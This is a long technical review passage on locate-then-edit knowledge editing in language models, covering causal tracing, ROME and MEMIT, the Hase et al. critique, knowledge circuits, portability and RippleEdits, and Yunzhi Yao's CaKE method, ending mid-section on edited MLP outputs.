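# Critiques of locate-then-edit knowledge editing and how Yunzhi Yao's work meets them

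## How locate-then-edit works and where Yunzhi Yao stands in the field

Knowledge editing means changing a trained language model's output about a chosen fact without retraining the whole model. A model learns facts from its training text, which can contain errors or become outdated, for example when a company appoints a new chief executive. Retraining a large model to correct one answer is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to edit the model directly. One family of methods, locate-then-edit, identifies the weights thought to hold a fact and then rewrites them. Yunzhi Yao, a researcher from Zhejiang University in China, has helped build this field and has also published some of the measurements that count against it.

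### Facts as triples, layers as memories

Researchers in this field write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, (s, r, o). *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) uses the running example (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). To test whether a model has this fact, researchers give it a prompt that expresses the subject and relation, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and check whether "Seattle" comes next. An edit keeps the subject and relation but changes the object, here to Paris. False targets like this are useful in experiments because the model is unlikely to have been trained on them, so a changed answer can be attributed to the edit.

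A transformer, the architecture behind these models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a vector called its hidden state. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two things to a token's state: an attention term *a*, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP term *m*, the output of a small feed-forward network that works on each token separately. For token *i* at layer *l*:

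$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

The MLP consists of two weight matrices with a nonlinear function between them. Geva and colleagues observed in 2021 that the pair can act as a key-value memory. The first matrix turns the incoming state into a pattern of neuron activity, called the key, and the second matrix turns that key into a value, which the layer adds to the token's state. On this theory, a state that encodes "Space Needle" produces a characteristic key, which retrieves a value carrying what the model has learned about the Space Needle, including its city. Geva and colleagues treated each neuron as a separate memory, whereas the editing method of Meng and colleagues depends on treating the whole second matrix as one linear memory that maps many keys to many values.

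### Causal tracing

The theory needs evidence that MLP layers help recall facts, and some indication of which layers do. To get both, Meng and colleagues devised causal tracing, which runs the model three times on the same prompt.

In the clean run, the experimenters give the model the unaltered prompt and save every hidden state. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before the first layer, which obscures which building the prompt is about and lowers the probability of "Seattle". The restored run repeats the corrupted one, except that at one token and one layer the experimenters put back the state saved from the clean run and let the computation continue from there. The increase in the probability of "Seattle" over the corrupted run is the indirect effect of that state. Repeating this for every token and layer maps where the information needed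 for the answer passes through the model.

On 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, corruption lowered the probability of the correct object by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one state, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only the MLP contributions around that site had an effect that peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. A second strong site lay in the last layers at the end of the prompt. Attention mattered more there, which was unsurprising because the model is about to output the answer at that point. The experimenters also froze the MLP computations in their corrupted condition while restoring a hidden state. Restoring states in the lowest layers then no longer recovered the answer, while freezing attention had no comparable effect.

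Meng and colleagues hypothesized from the tracing data that MLP layers in the middle of the network recall properties of the subject while the model processes the subject's last token, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well, which would allow an editor to change just one of them. Both claims go beyond the tracing data. As Hase and colleagues argued in 2023, a state can carry information at a layer whose weights are not the best place to change that information.

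### ROME and MEMIT

ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, was the test that Meng and colleagues made of their own hypothesis. Let *W* be the second MLP matrix at the chosen layer, *K* the keys it normally receives and *V* the values it returns for them. The aim is a new matrix that returns a chosen value *v\** for a chosen key *k\** and otherwise departs as little as possible from the old pairings:

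$$\text{minimize } \lVert \hat{W}K - V \rVert \quad \text{such that } \hat{W}k_* = v_*$$

This problem has an exact solution:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

*C* = *KK*ᵀ summarises how keys usually vary, and Meng and colleagues estimated it from a sample of Wikipedia text. The added term is called "rank-one" because it is a column vector times a row vector. When the new matrix is multiplied by *k\**, the denominator of Λ cancels, leaving *Wk\** + (*v\** − *Wk\**), which is the intended output *v\**. For any other key *k*, the output moves by Λ times the number *k\**ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*, which is small when *k* has little in common with *k\** and grows as *k* resembles it more.

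To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME first computes the key. It feeds the model short random texts that end in "Space Needle", records the neuron activations inside the MLP at the last token of the name, and averages them so that the key represents the subject alone. To get the value, ROME leaves the weights unchanged and searches for a vector that makes the model complete the prompt with "Paris" when it replaces the MLP's output at that token. A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the edit changes the tower's location but not what kind of thing the model takes it to be. ROME then writes the pair into *W* with the formula above. When the edited model reads "Space Needle", the name produces something close to *k\**, the matrix returns something close to *v\**, and attention carries the new city forward to the answer.

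This calculation does not include the other facts that should change with the city, such as the country the tower stands in. They change only if the rest of the network uses the new value.

ROME edits one fact at a time. MEMIT (Meng and colleagues, 2023) extends the same approach to many facts at once and spreads the changes over several layers. Yao, Wang and colleagues tested MEMIT in *Editing Large Language Models* (2023) and found that it could make up to 1,000 edits at once with little loss of accuracy on the edited facts, although answers to unrelated questions began to change at 1,000 edits.

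### How researchers score an edit

The 2023 paper by Yao and colleagues formally defines the three standard scores. Here *f* is the model before the edit, *f*ₑ is the model after it, and (*x*ₑ, *y*ₑ) is the edited prompt and its new answer.

Reliability is the share of edits for which *f*ₑ answers *x*ₑ with *y*ₑ. Generalization is the same accuracy on rephrasings of the prompt, for instance "Which city is home to the Space Needle?" Locality is the share of unrelated prompts on which *f*ₑ and *f* give the same answer:

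$$\text{locality} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim O(x_e, y_e)}\; \mathbb{1}\{f_e(x) = f(x)\}$$

where *O*(*x*ₑ, *y*ₑ) is the set of inputs outside the scope of the edit. The definition asks for sameness, so a wrong answer that stays wrong counts in the method's favour.

The usual protocol makes one edit, scores it, and undoes it before the next. Sequential editing keeps each edit, so the changes accumulate in the same weights, as they would in a model updated over a year. A multi-hop question requires chaining together two or more facts. For example, after an edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris, a model has to combine the new location with the fact that Paris is in France to say which country the Space Needle is in.

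In-context editing is the main alternative to locate-then-edit that leaves the model's weights unchanged. It states the new fact in the prompt and relies on the model to use it. It also has trouble with chains of facts. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Knowledge Injection for In-Context Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Su and colleagues describe existing versions as unreliable, particularly on multi-hop tasks.

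### The 2023 comparison

By 2023 researchers had developed many editing methods but had tested them on different models and under different conditions. In *Editing Large Language Models*, joint first authors Yao and Peng Wang sorted the methods into families and tested them under one protocol. The main division is between methods that preserve the model's weights and methods that modify them. The first group includes SERAC and the in-context method IKE, which keep a memory of edits and consult it when a relevant question arrives, and T-Patcher, which adds a few trainable neurons. The second group includes locate-then-edit methods, such as ROME, MEMIT and the older Knowledge Neurons, and meta-learning methods, such as MEND, which train a second network to predict the weight change.

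The comparison used two sets of facts, ZsRE and CounterFact, and two main models, T5-XL and the six-billion-parameter GPT-J. These were some of the results for GPT-J on ZsRE, in per cent:

| Method | Approach | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | locate-then-edit | 99.18 | 94.90 | 99.19 |
| MEMIT | locate-then-edit | 99.23 | 87.16 | 99.62 |
| Knowledge Neurons | locate-then-edit | 11.34 | 9.40 | 90.03 |
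| MEND | meta-learning | 98.15 | 97.66 | 97.39 |
| SERAC | memory of edits | 90.16 | 89.96 | 99.90 |
| IKE | in-context editing | 99.96 | 99.87 | 59.21 |
| FT-L | fine-tuning of ROME's layer | 54.70 | 49.20 | 37.24 |

The first row shows why the paradigm looked like a success. ROME inserted the new fact almost every time, the model usually still gave that fact when the question was rephrased, and nearly every unrelated answer stayed the same. The scores come from an earlier generation of models, and even then some of them called for caution. FT-L, which applies ordinary fine-tuning to the layer that ROME edits, did far worse, so much of ROME's success came from its update rule. Knowledge Neurons, which also locates a fact before editing it, failed almost nine times in ten.

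The locality figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Meng and colleagues had already warned that ZsRE is not a sensitive test of damage, because its unrelated questions cover a vast range of subjects, while an edit is most likely to affect subjects close to the edited one. Yao and colleagues added a harder test that placed the edited statement before an unrelated question, and ROME's locality on GPT-J fell to 50.35.

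They also found a limit that follows from ROME's formula, which requires inverting the matrix *C*. The inversion worked on GPT-NeoX-20B, where reliability on ZsRE was 99.34, but the matrix could not be inverted on OPT-13B, where reliability was only 22.23.

### Yao as contributor and critic

The 2023 paper also introduced portability, a test of whether an edited fact carries over to related questions, and reported that ROME deteriorated somewhere between 10 and 100 successive edits. In later work on editing, Yao tries to explain and repair such failures. A 2024 paper describes knowledge circuits, the parts of a network that together produce a fact. Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) use that idea in *CaKE* to design an editing method for multi-hop questions.

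Yao has also helped develop tools for the field. The code for the 2023 comparison is part of EasyEdit, an open-source editing library from the Zhejiang group. Yao co-authored its 2025 successor, EasyEdit2, which steers a model's behaviour while it runs, without changing its parameters.

In an undated progress report, *Reflection on Knowledge Editing Charting the Next Steps*, Yao, Chen and colleagues call knowledge editing "still in its infancy" and warn that benchmark scores can overstate how well edits work. For example, a model edited to know a company's new chief executive may answer the direct question correctly but give the old answer when the same fact comes up inside a story or a multi-hop question. They also report that AlphaEdit, which they call the most popular editing method, has high accuracy on paraphrase tests but produces unsatisfactory text in actual use.

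Yao did the CaKE work while visiting the University of California, Los Angeles. More recent papers again list Yao's affiliation as Zhejiang University. One of them, *TokenPilot* (Xu, Xue and colleagues, 2026), presents a system for cutting the cost of long sessions with AI agents. Yao's ACL Anthology page lists eight papers from 2026, all with someone else as first author. Several deal with memory for agents or with how models handle conflicting information in a prompt, which suggests that Yao's interest is shifting from rewriting stored facts towards managing knowledge outside the weights.

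Two of the eight papers are closely related to editing. *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?* (2026), led by Barry Menglong Yao (not Yunzhi Yao), extends the circuit idea from single facts to whole concepts. In *Why Steering Works* (2026), Xu, Wu and colleagues treat local weight changes and steering as versions of one operation, and find that pushing a model harder towards a target makes its output less coherent and less fit for the task. They did not test ROME, but their local updates alter the same MLP matrix that ROME rewrites.

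Yao has thus both contributed to the locate-then-edit paradigm and provided evidence against it. Critics have raised three objections. The first is that locating a fact does not show where to edit it, a point Hase and colleagues made about causal tracing. The second is that editing a fact does not update the facts that depend on it. Shi, Huang and colleagues, in *EchoEdit*, still describe existing methods as generally struggling with these ripple effects, above all in multi-hop reasoning. The third is that many edits in a row ruin the model. Chi Zhang, Mengqi Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, report that sequential editing often destroys a model's general abilities, especially when the method modifies the weights.

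## Does finding a fact show where to edit it? Hase et al. and knowledge circuits

Meng and colleagues supported the link between locating and editing by showing that, on average over many facts, the layers causal tracing pointed to were also good layers to edit. But averages can hide differences between facts. If location guides editing, a fact that tracing places around layer 18 should be easier to change at layer 18 than one it places around layer 3. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this prediction one fact at a time in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*

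### Comparing tracing with editing, fact by fact

The main experiment used GPT-J, which has 28 layers. Hase and colleagues took about a tenth of the CounterFact dataset and kept the 652 facts that GPT-J already completed correctly, so that there was something to locate. For each fact, they measured at several layers how strongly tracing linked the fact to that layer and how well editing the layer worked.

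Their tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that returns when clean MLP states go back into the corrupted run:

$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p(o_{\text{true}} \mid s_{\text{noise}}, r, v) - p(o_{\text{true}} \mid s_{\text{noise}}, r)}{p(o_{\text{true}} \mid s, r) - p(o_{\text{true}} \mid s_{\text{noise}}, r)}$$

Here *s*ₙₒᵢₛₑ is the subject with noise added and *v* is the set of restored states, taken from five adjacent layers. A value of 0 means restoring them did nothing, and 1 means the correct answer recovered fully.

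The rewrite score measures the edit. It is the rise in the probability of the new, false answer, as a share of the largest rise possible:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}}(o_{\text{false}} \mid s, r) - p_{\text{before}}(o_{\text{false}} \mid s, r)}{1 - p_{\text{before}}(o_{\text{false}} \mid s, r)}$$

ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J by default, and MEMIT edits a short range of layers near it, but for many facts the tracing effect peaked in other layers, such as 1–3 or 16–20. ROME still reached an average rewrite score of 99 per cent at layer 6, so it changed many facts at a layer where tracing had not located them.

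The comparison within layer 6 was stronger evidence against using tracing to choose where to edit. The correlation between a fact's tracing effect and its rewrite score there was −0.13, so facts with larger tracing effects were, if anything, very slightly harder to edit at that layer. If tracing were a good guide, the correlation would be strongly positive. In most other layers, it was close to zero.

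Hase and colleagues also measured how well the choice of layer and the tracing effect predict the rewrite score across all the layers they tested. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent. So once we know which layer ROME is editing, knowing where tracing locates the fact hardly helps us predict whether the edit will work.

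Much of the 94.7 per cent of variance explained by the choice of layer probably comes from failures at layer 28, the last one tested, since ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every other layer. Nearly uniform success at those layers also leaves little variation for tracing to predict. But tracing's small contribution does not depend on these near-ceiling scores. On paraphrased prompts, the choice of layer explained only 27.9 per cent of the variance in scores, and tracing added just 2.4 points.

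Another possible explanation is that most facts are spread so thinly over the network that any edited layer holds part of them. To test this, Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, and found that tracing added 0.2 points. The conclusion also held for GPT-2 XL, for the ZsRE dataset, and when they instead located facts by setting MLP outputs to zero and measuring how much the answer's probability fell.

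### Making the edit resemble the tracing

Perhaps tracing failed because it identifies states that restore a true answer, whereas the standard edit inserts a false one. Hase and colleagues designed four other editing tasks, some much closer to tracing, and tried each with ROME, MEMIT, and fine-tuning of either one layer or five.

| Task | Aim of the edit | Most that tracing added, in points |
|---|---|---|
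| Error injection (the standard task) | produce a new, false answer | 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | produce the answer the model gives when the subject is noisy | 1.5 |
| Fact erasure | make the true answer less likely | 0.3 |
| Fact amplification | make the true answer more likely | 1.1 |
| Fact forcing | produce the true answer although the subject is noisy | 3.2 |

Tracing was almost no help with erasure. This is perhaps the most surprising row, because knowing where a model keeps a fact ought to help someone delete it. Tracing helped most with fact forcing, which copies the set-up of causal tracing and has little practical use. Even for fact forcing, the choice of layer mattered far more than the tracing results.

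### Why an edit can work in the wrong place

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override a fact stored in another. Because the outputs of the layers add up, a strong enough addition at one layer could outweigh what five or ten others contribute. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." But they also point out that later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones, and that swapping the layers of a transformer badly damages it, so it ought to matter where new information enters. They left this puzzle to later work.

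Hase et al. claim less than the slogan "localization does not inform editing" suggests. They do not dismiss causal tracing, which helped reveal the role of MLP layers at the subject's last token, and ROME does work better on average when it edits at that token than at others. They also think interpretability can probably improve editing in some cases. Their evidence covers short English prompts and two models, the larger with six billion parameters.

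The finding also weakens a common argument in which researchers claim to have located a behaviour, edit the model there, and treat the edit's success as confirmation. If edits succeed in many places, one success confirms little. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, examined this by searching for the best possible edit at a given location. They found a case in which optimal edits at random locations could work as well as retraining the whole model. ROME's high scores are therefore poor evidence that the facts were in the layer it edited, even though they are good evidence that the method works.

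### From single layers to circuits

Yao's reply starts from the idea that researchers had been looking for the wrong kind of object. Niu and colleagues had already argued in 2024 that saying facts are stored in particular MLP neurons was at best an oversimplification. In the same year, Yao, Zhang and colleagues proposed in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* that researchers look for the whole set of components that together produce a fact, including attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention layer).

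They treat the model as a graph. The nodes are the input, every attention head, every MLP layer and the output. Because each component reads the sum of everything written before it, nearly every node has a connection to every later one. The search for a circuit goes through these connections in order:

1. Cut one connection by replacing what it carries with zero.
2. Run the model on the prompt and measure how far the log-probability of the correct answer falls.
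3. If the fall is smaller than a threshold τ, delete the connection for good. Otherwise keep it.
4. Move to the next connection, working with whatever is left of the graph.

In symbols, with *G* for the current graph and *e* for the connection, the score is

$$S(e) = \log p_{G}(o \mid s, r) - \log p_{G \setminus e}(o \mid s, r)$$

Yao and colleagues tried thresholds of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.005. At 0.02, a connection is kept if cutting it lowers the answer's probability from, for example, 50 to 49 per cent. The circuit will have gaps if the threshold is too high and include useless connections if it is too low. Finding the circuit for one type of knowledge took one to two days in GPT-2 Medium, which was a small model even then.

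A circuit should be able to do the job alone. To test this, Yao and colleagues built a circuit for each of 14 types of knowledge, removed everything else from the model, and checked whether the correct answer was still among its ten most likely next tokens, a measure called Hit@10. On the facts used to build the circuits, the average was 0.73, against 0.98 for the full model, although the circuits contained less than a tenth of the original graph. They then tried facts that had played no part in the construction:

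| Type of knowledge | Full model, facts used to build | Circuit, facts used to build | Full model, held-out facts | Circuit, held-out facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country and language | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Landmark and country | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Capital city | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Colour inside a fruit | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| Average of all 14 types | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.47 |

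Random circuits of the same size scored 0.00 on the held-out facts. This rules out the possibility that any small part of the network would work, but the control is weak because deleting nine-tenths of a network's connections at random usually breaks it.

Results varied widely around the averages. For fruit colours the circuit lost most of what the full model could do, so the search must have removed something important. For languages the circuit did far better than the full model, which Yao and colleagues attribute to noise from the components outside the circuit. The search rule may also contribute, because it deletes any connection that scores below the threshold, including those that were suppressing the correct answer. A circuit built this way can be good at producing an answer without matching how the full model produces it. Some tests were also small. The dataset has only 24 facts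 about countries and their languages.

The circuits give a more detailed picture of recall than causal tracing does. In the circuit for "The official language of France is French", one attention head, which Yao and colleagues call a relation head, attends to the word "language" and promotes words related to languages. A mover head carries information from "France" to the end of the prompt. An MLP layer combines the information from both heads, and "French" becomes the most likely next word. Several later heads then strengthen that prediction. In this account, the answer builds up gradually over many layers, and no single component holds the fact.

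### What an edit does to a circuit

Yao and colleagues next compared circuits before and after an edit, using the prompt "Platform Controller Hub was created by" and the answer "Intel". The unedited GPT-2 Medium gives "Intel" a probability close to zero. One mover head in the model's sixteenth layer attends to "Controller" and copies that word forward.

After a ROME edit, the same head outputs "Intel" instead. ROME has written the new information into the model's representation of the subject, and the mover head extracts it from there. "Intel" then rises over the following layers until it is the top candidate. Fine-tuning a single MLP layer changes the answer more directly. When Yao and colleagues fine-tuned the lowest layer, its output gave "Intel" so much weight that it became the top candidate at once and dominated the later layers. The appendix to *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*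 (2024) shows the same contrast for edits at layers 6, 12 and 18. With fine-tuning, the answer jumps up the ranking at the edited layer, whereas with ROME it peaks a few layers later.

Both edited models also tended to answer "Intel" when asked who created Windows Server, which is a Microsoft product. Yao and colleagues call this overfitting. For fine-tuning the reason is fairly clear, since the edited layer pushes the output towards "Intel" almost regardless of the subject. A ROME edit can also change the answers for other subjects with similar keys. Two names from computing may well have similar keys, though the experimenters did not measure this.

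Yao and colleagues conclude that their finding supports Hase and colleagues, and that edits "may not alter the storage but merely add signals into the knowledge ..." This fits the override hypothesis well and makes it more concrete. If mover heads pick up whatever has accumulated at the subject's position, an editor can add the new answer at any of several layers below them and it will still reach the output.

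However, the Intel case only weakly supports the first half of that sentence. The unedited model gave "Intel" almost no probability, so the edit supplied an answer the model had not been producing. Showing that an edit leaves old storage intact would require replacing a fact the model recalls and then finding the old fact still stored.

*The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (April 2026) comes closer to such a test. Gu, Huang and colleagues edited 1,000 facts in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then made the model choose between its old answer and the new one in a multiple-choice question. They call it "surface compliance" when a model writes the new answer to an open question but does not choose it from a list. This happened often with two recent editors, RLEdit and UltraEdit. With RLEdit, the model wrote the new answer 72.5 per cent of the time but chose it only 41.9 per cent of the time, not far above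 the unedited model's 33.7 per cent.

AlphaEdit, the only locate-then-edit method in the study, did much better, with the model choosing the new answer in 79.4 per cent of cases. It also caused the largest shift in answers to unrelated questions. Gu and colleagues interpret the 79.4 per cent result as a real change of memory, which counts against the view that locate-then-edit methods always just add a signal on top of the old fact. But multiple-choice answers only measure behaviour, and a strong enough added signal could produce the same ones. When the prompt included a passage supporting the old answer, the AlphaEdit model chose the new one only 5.9 per cent of the time. The old fact may still have been there, or the model may just have followed the passage.

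### Does circuit membership predict a successful edit?

Yao and colleagues thus offer an explanation of why tracing fails to guide editing, but they do not show that circuits would guide it better. To show that, they would need to run an experiment like Hase and colleagues' with circuits in place of tracing, editing components inside and outside a fact's circuit to see whether those inside make better targets. The knowledge circuits paper compares how edits at different layers affect the circuit, but never uses the circuit to predict which edits will succeed.

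The earliest evidence suggests that finding a fact does not show where to edit it. Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024), in *Understanding Language Model Circuits through Knowledge Editing*, split the weights of the smallest GPT-2 model into a circuit and an equally large remainder, then fine-tuned each half on 198 false statements, such as "A British Shorthair is a kind of dog". Before the edits, the circuit gave the true answers a higher probability than the remainder did. After the edits, it was much worse at producing the new answers. The new answers had a median negative log-probability of 7.78 in the circuit and 0.0126 in the remainder, or probabilities of about 0.04 and 99 per cent. Random halves of the network showed no such gap.

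On this evidence, edits work less well on weights inside a circuit than on weights outside it, which is the opposite of what locate-then-edit needs. But the experiment differs quite a bit from ordinary editing. Ge and colleagues found their circuits by training on true-or-false and grammar tasks instead of tracing individual facts, and they set all the weights outside the half being edited to zero. When they edited the full model, it learned the new answers best of all.

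The strongest result in favour of circuits is more recent. Yao's own later method, CaKE, uses circuits to design training examples and then trains all the layers. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, use circuits to select the weights. Their method, MCircKE, estimates how much each connection contributes to an answer, keeps the few thousand with the largest contributions, and trains small additions to only those weight matrices that belong to the resulting circuit. On 1,000 edits to GPT-2 Large, they compared this with three other choices of what to train:

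| Part of the model trained | Correct on the edited fact, % | Correct on multi-hop questions, % |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit | 73.17 | 67.73 |
| The whole model | 61.40 | 39.30 |
| All MLP layers and nothing else | 58.85 | 26.00 |
| The same number of random connections | 26.35 | 15.13 |

The knowledge circuits paper lacked this kind of control, and the gap here is large. Training only the circuit even beat training all the weights, which suggests that leaving the other weights alone helps.

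Zhao and colleagues' result does not yet overturn the finding of Hase and colleagues, for three reasons. First, they matched the random control by number of connections, so it may have had a different number of trained weights. Second, they searched for each circuit with a chained question, such as one about the head of state of a footballer's country, which gave the method information about the kind of reasoning the test would require. Third, their comparison does not show whether a circuit suits one fact in particular or facts in general. Hase and colleagues found that some layers are better to edit than others, whichever fact is being edited, but that choosing the layer to suit the fact failed. Zhao and colleagues report that circuits for different facts overlap much more than chance would predict. They did not try editing one fact through another fact's circuit, which would show whether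 searching for each fact's own circuit is worthwhile.

Tracing has also regained some support. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right. They moved a window of four edited layers through the network and compared edit success with the tracing effect at each position. In one model, LLaDA, the two had a rank correlation of 0.98. Because this comparison uses averages over many facts, as Meng and colleagues' did, it is compatible with a correlation near zero for individual facts.

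In a second model, Dream, even the averages diverged. The tracing effect declined after the early and middle layers, but the success of edits did not decline with it. Two other methods of locating facts agreed closely with tracing in Dream, each with a correlation of 0.98, so faulty tracing did not cause the mismatch. Even this agreement on where the model recalls facts did not show where to edit them. Park and Jo chose which layers to edit in each model by trying the edits and measuring which worked best.

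## Does an edited fact spread to the facts that depend on it? RippleEdits, portability and CaKE

A ROME edit does not separately update the facts that depend on the new one, and informal experiments in 2022 suggested that these often stay unchanged. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, GPT-2 described the tower's Roman surroundings when the prompt named the tower, but when the prompt started from Rome, it wrote about the Colosseum, as it had before the edit. Another edit changed the French actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English. The model answered "English" when the prompt used her name, but still answered "French" when the prompt identified her by one of her films.

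In 2023, two groups tried to measure how common such failures are, which a few hand-picked prompts cannot show. Yao and colleagues introduced the portability score, and Cohen, Biran and colleagues built the RippleEdits benchmark, described in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023). The groups worked in parallel, and each cites the other only briefly.

### Portability

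The usual generalization score only tests whether an edited model gives the new answer when the question is reworded. Yao and colleagues wanted to test whether the edit also changes the model's answers about facts that depend on it. In their example, an edit changes the university that Watts Humphrey attended from Trinity College to the University of Michigan. The edited model should then answer Ann Arbor, not Dublin, when asked which city he lived in as a student.

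Portability is the edited model's average accuracy on a set *P* of such questions:

$$\text{portability} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim P(x_e, y_e)}\; \mathbb{1}\{f_e(x) = y\}$$

The set has three parts. Alias questions refer to the subject by another name. Reversed questions start from the new object. For example, if an edit gives a man a new wife, the model should also name him as her husband. One-hop questions, like the one about Ann Arbor, need one further fact that the edit does not mention.

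GPT-4 wrote the one-hop questions, and human evaluators checked them. To exclude further facts the model had not learned, Yao and colleagues kept a question only if the right answer was already among the model's ten most likely next tokens. This standard is generous, since a model that ranks Ann Arbor tenth would not normally output it as an answer. Some failures may therefore occur because the model had learned the further fact poorly, rather than because of the edit.

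These are the GPT-J scores on ZsRE, in per cent:

| Method | Edited question | Alias | Reversed | One-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 99.18 | 37.42 | 46.42 | 50.91 |
| In-context editing (IKE) | 99.96 | 88.77 | 92.96 | 55.38 |

With ROME, the new fact carried over to only about half of the one-hop questions and even fewer of the others. In-context editing did far better on aliases and reversed questions. Reversed questions are easy for it because the prompt contains both names and the model can copy the right one. But it led ROME by less than five points on one-hop questions, where the model has to supply a fact that is not in the prompt.

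### RippleEdits

Cohen and colleagues define the ripple effect of an edit as the set of facts that a model has to add, change or remove to stay consistent with the edit. The size of this set varies a lot. Moving Rome to France would change many facts, including the Colosseum's country and the city's language, while giving the musician Prince a new sibling would change far fewer.

RippleEdits covers facts within two steps of the edited subject or object and applies six criteria. Here they are for an edit that makes Nicholas Carminowe a sibling of Prince, next to the closest test in the 2023 comparison by Yao and colleagues:

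| Criterion | What should be true after the edit | Closest test by Yao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Prince is a sibling of Carminowe | Reversed questions |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's | One-hop questions |
| Compositionality II | The founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, has Carminowe as a sibling | None |
| Subject aliasing | Prince Roger Nelson has Carminowe as a sibling | Alias questions |
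| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling | None |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is still the same person | A locality test on the subject's other attributes |

The edits include 2,000 facts recently added to the Wikidata knowledge base, 1,000 false facts about randomly chosen subjects and 1,000 false facts about popular ones. Cohen and colleagues scored only edits that had worked on the direct question, and only test questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. A failed edit or missing background knowledge therefore cannot explain a low score.

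ROME, MEMIT and MEND averaged between 38 and 66 per cent accuracy, depending on the model and the type of fact. A simple form of in-context editing, which put a sentence beginning "Imagine that" before the question, beat ROME by 29 points on the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA and by more than 10 on GPT-NeoX.

Popular subjects were especially hard. On GPT-J, ROME scored 53.8 on logical generalization for random subjects but 5.5 for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest this is because popular subjects have more connected facts. If so, edits spread worst for the subjects people are most likely to ask about.

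They also examined 200 questions that LLaMA got wrong after ROME edits. The model gave its old answer to only 20.5 per cent of them, declined to answer 45 per cent, for example by writing "unknown", and gave a wrong or irrelevant answer to the remaining 34.5 per cent. So most of these edits did affect the related fact, but they removed the old answer without producing the right one. With in-context editing, 71 per cent of the failures were refusals, which are less likely to mislead a user.

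The results of both tests favour in-context editing, but they differ on aliases. Accuracy on aliases was at least 86.8 per cent in every RippleEdits setting, against 37.42 per cent for ROME in the portability test. Part of the gap may arise because RippleEdits drops questions the model could not answer before the edit, which leaves mainly aliases that the model already connects with the subject. ROME's weakness on aliases is therefore less certain than its weakness on chains of facts, which appeared in both tests.

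### Why the new fact does not reach the answer

Yao's first explanation came from the circuit analysis in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*. In one experiment, an edit changed the home country of the fashion designer Thierry Mugler from France to China. When asked for the official currency of his home country, and for its capital, the edited model answered "China" to both questions, which the unedited model had answered correctly. A mover head that had extracted the answer to the second step before the edit now extracted "China". The new fact had reached the end of the prompt, but it was so dominant that it replaced the answer it should have led to.

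In the same experiments, however, the unedited model still gave the right answer when the experimenters removed the words about the home country from the question. It may therefore have linked Mugler directly to the currency rather than through France. If so, changing his country would not change that link.

CaKE, short for Circuit-aware Knowledge Editing, starts from a more detailed account of how models answer two-hop questions. Yao and colleagues presented it at the EMNLP conference in November 2025. Their running example is the prompt "The capital of the country that Eddie Mathews was a citizen of is". To complete it, a model has to get from Mathews to the United States, which they call the bridge entity, and from there to Washington. They describe three stages:

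1. Early layers work out the bridge entity at the last token of the phrase about Mathews.
2. Middle layers carry the bridge entity and the second relation, "capital", to the last token of the prompt.
3. Later layers combine the two and produce the answer.

To test this account, Yao and colleagues replaced hidden states at the last token. For a question about the currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, they replaced the representation of France with one of China and checked whether the answer became "renminbi". These swaps worked 85.35 per cent of the time in LLaMA-3 8B and 97.29 per cent in Qwen2.5 7B. Swapping the relation, such as "capital" for "official currency", worked only about 56 and 55 per cent of the time. The evidence therefore supports the account more strongly for the bridge entity than for the relation.

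Unedited models also fail at chains of facts that they can recall separately. When LLaMA answered a two-hop question correctly, the experimenters could detect the bridge entity at the last token in 67.8 per cent of cases. Among questions where the model could not use the second fact in any chain, they detected it in only 17.7 per cent. In those cases it first appeared around layer 21 of 32 on average, compared with layer 13 in the successful cases, which may have left too few layers to finish the computation. Manually copying the information to the last token repaired many of these failures. Editing therefore does not cause every error that an edited model makes on such chains.

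Editing adds a problem of its own, because most methods change the model at a particular depth. Yao and colleagues write the output of an edited MLP layer as

$$\text{output}(x) = Wx + G(x)\,\delta(x)$$

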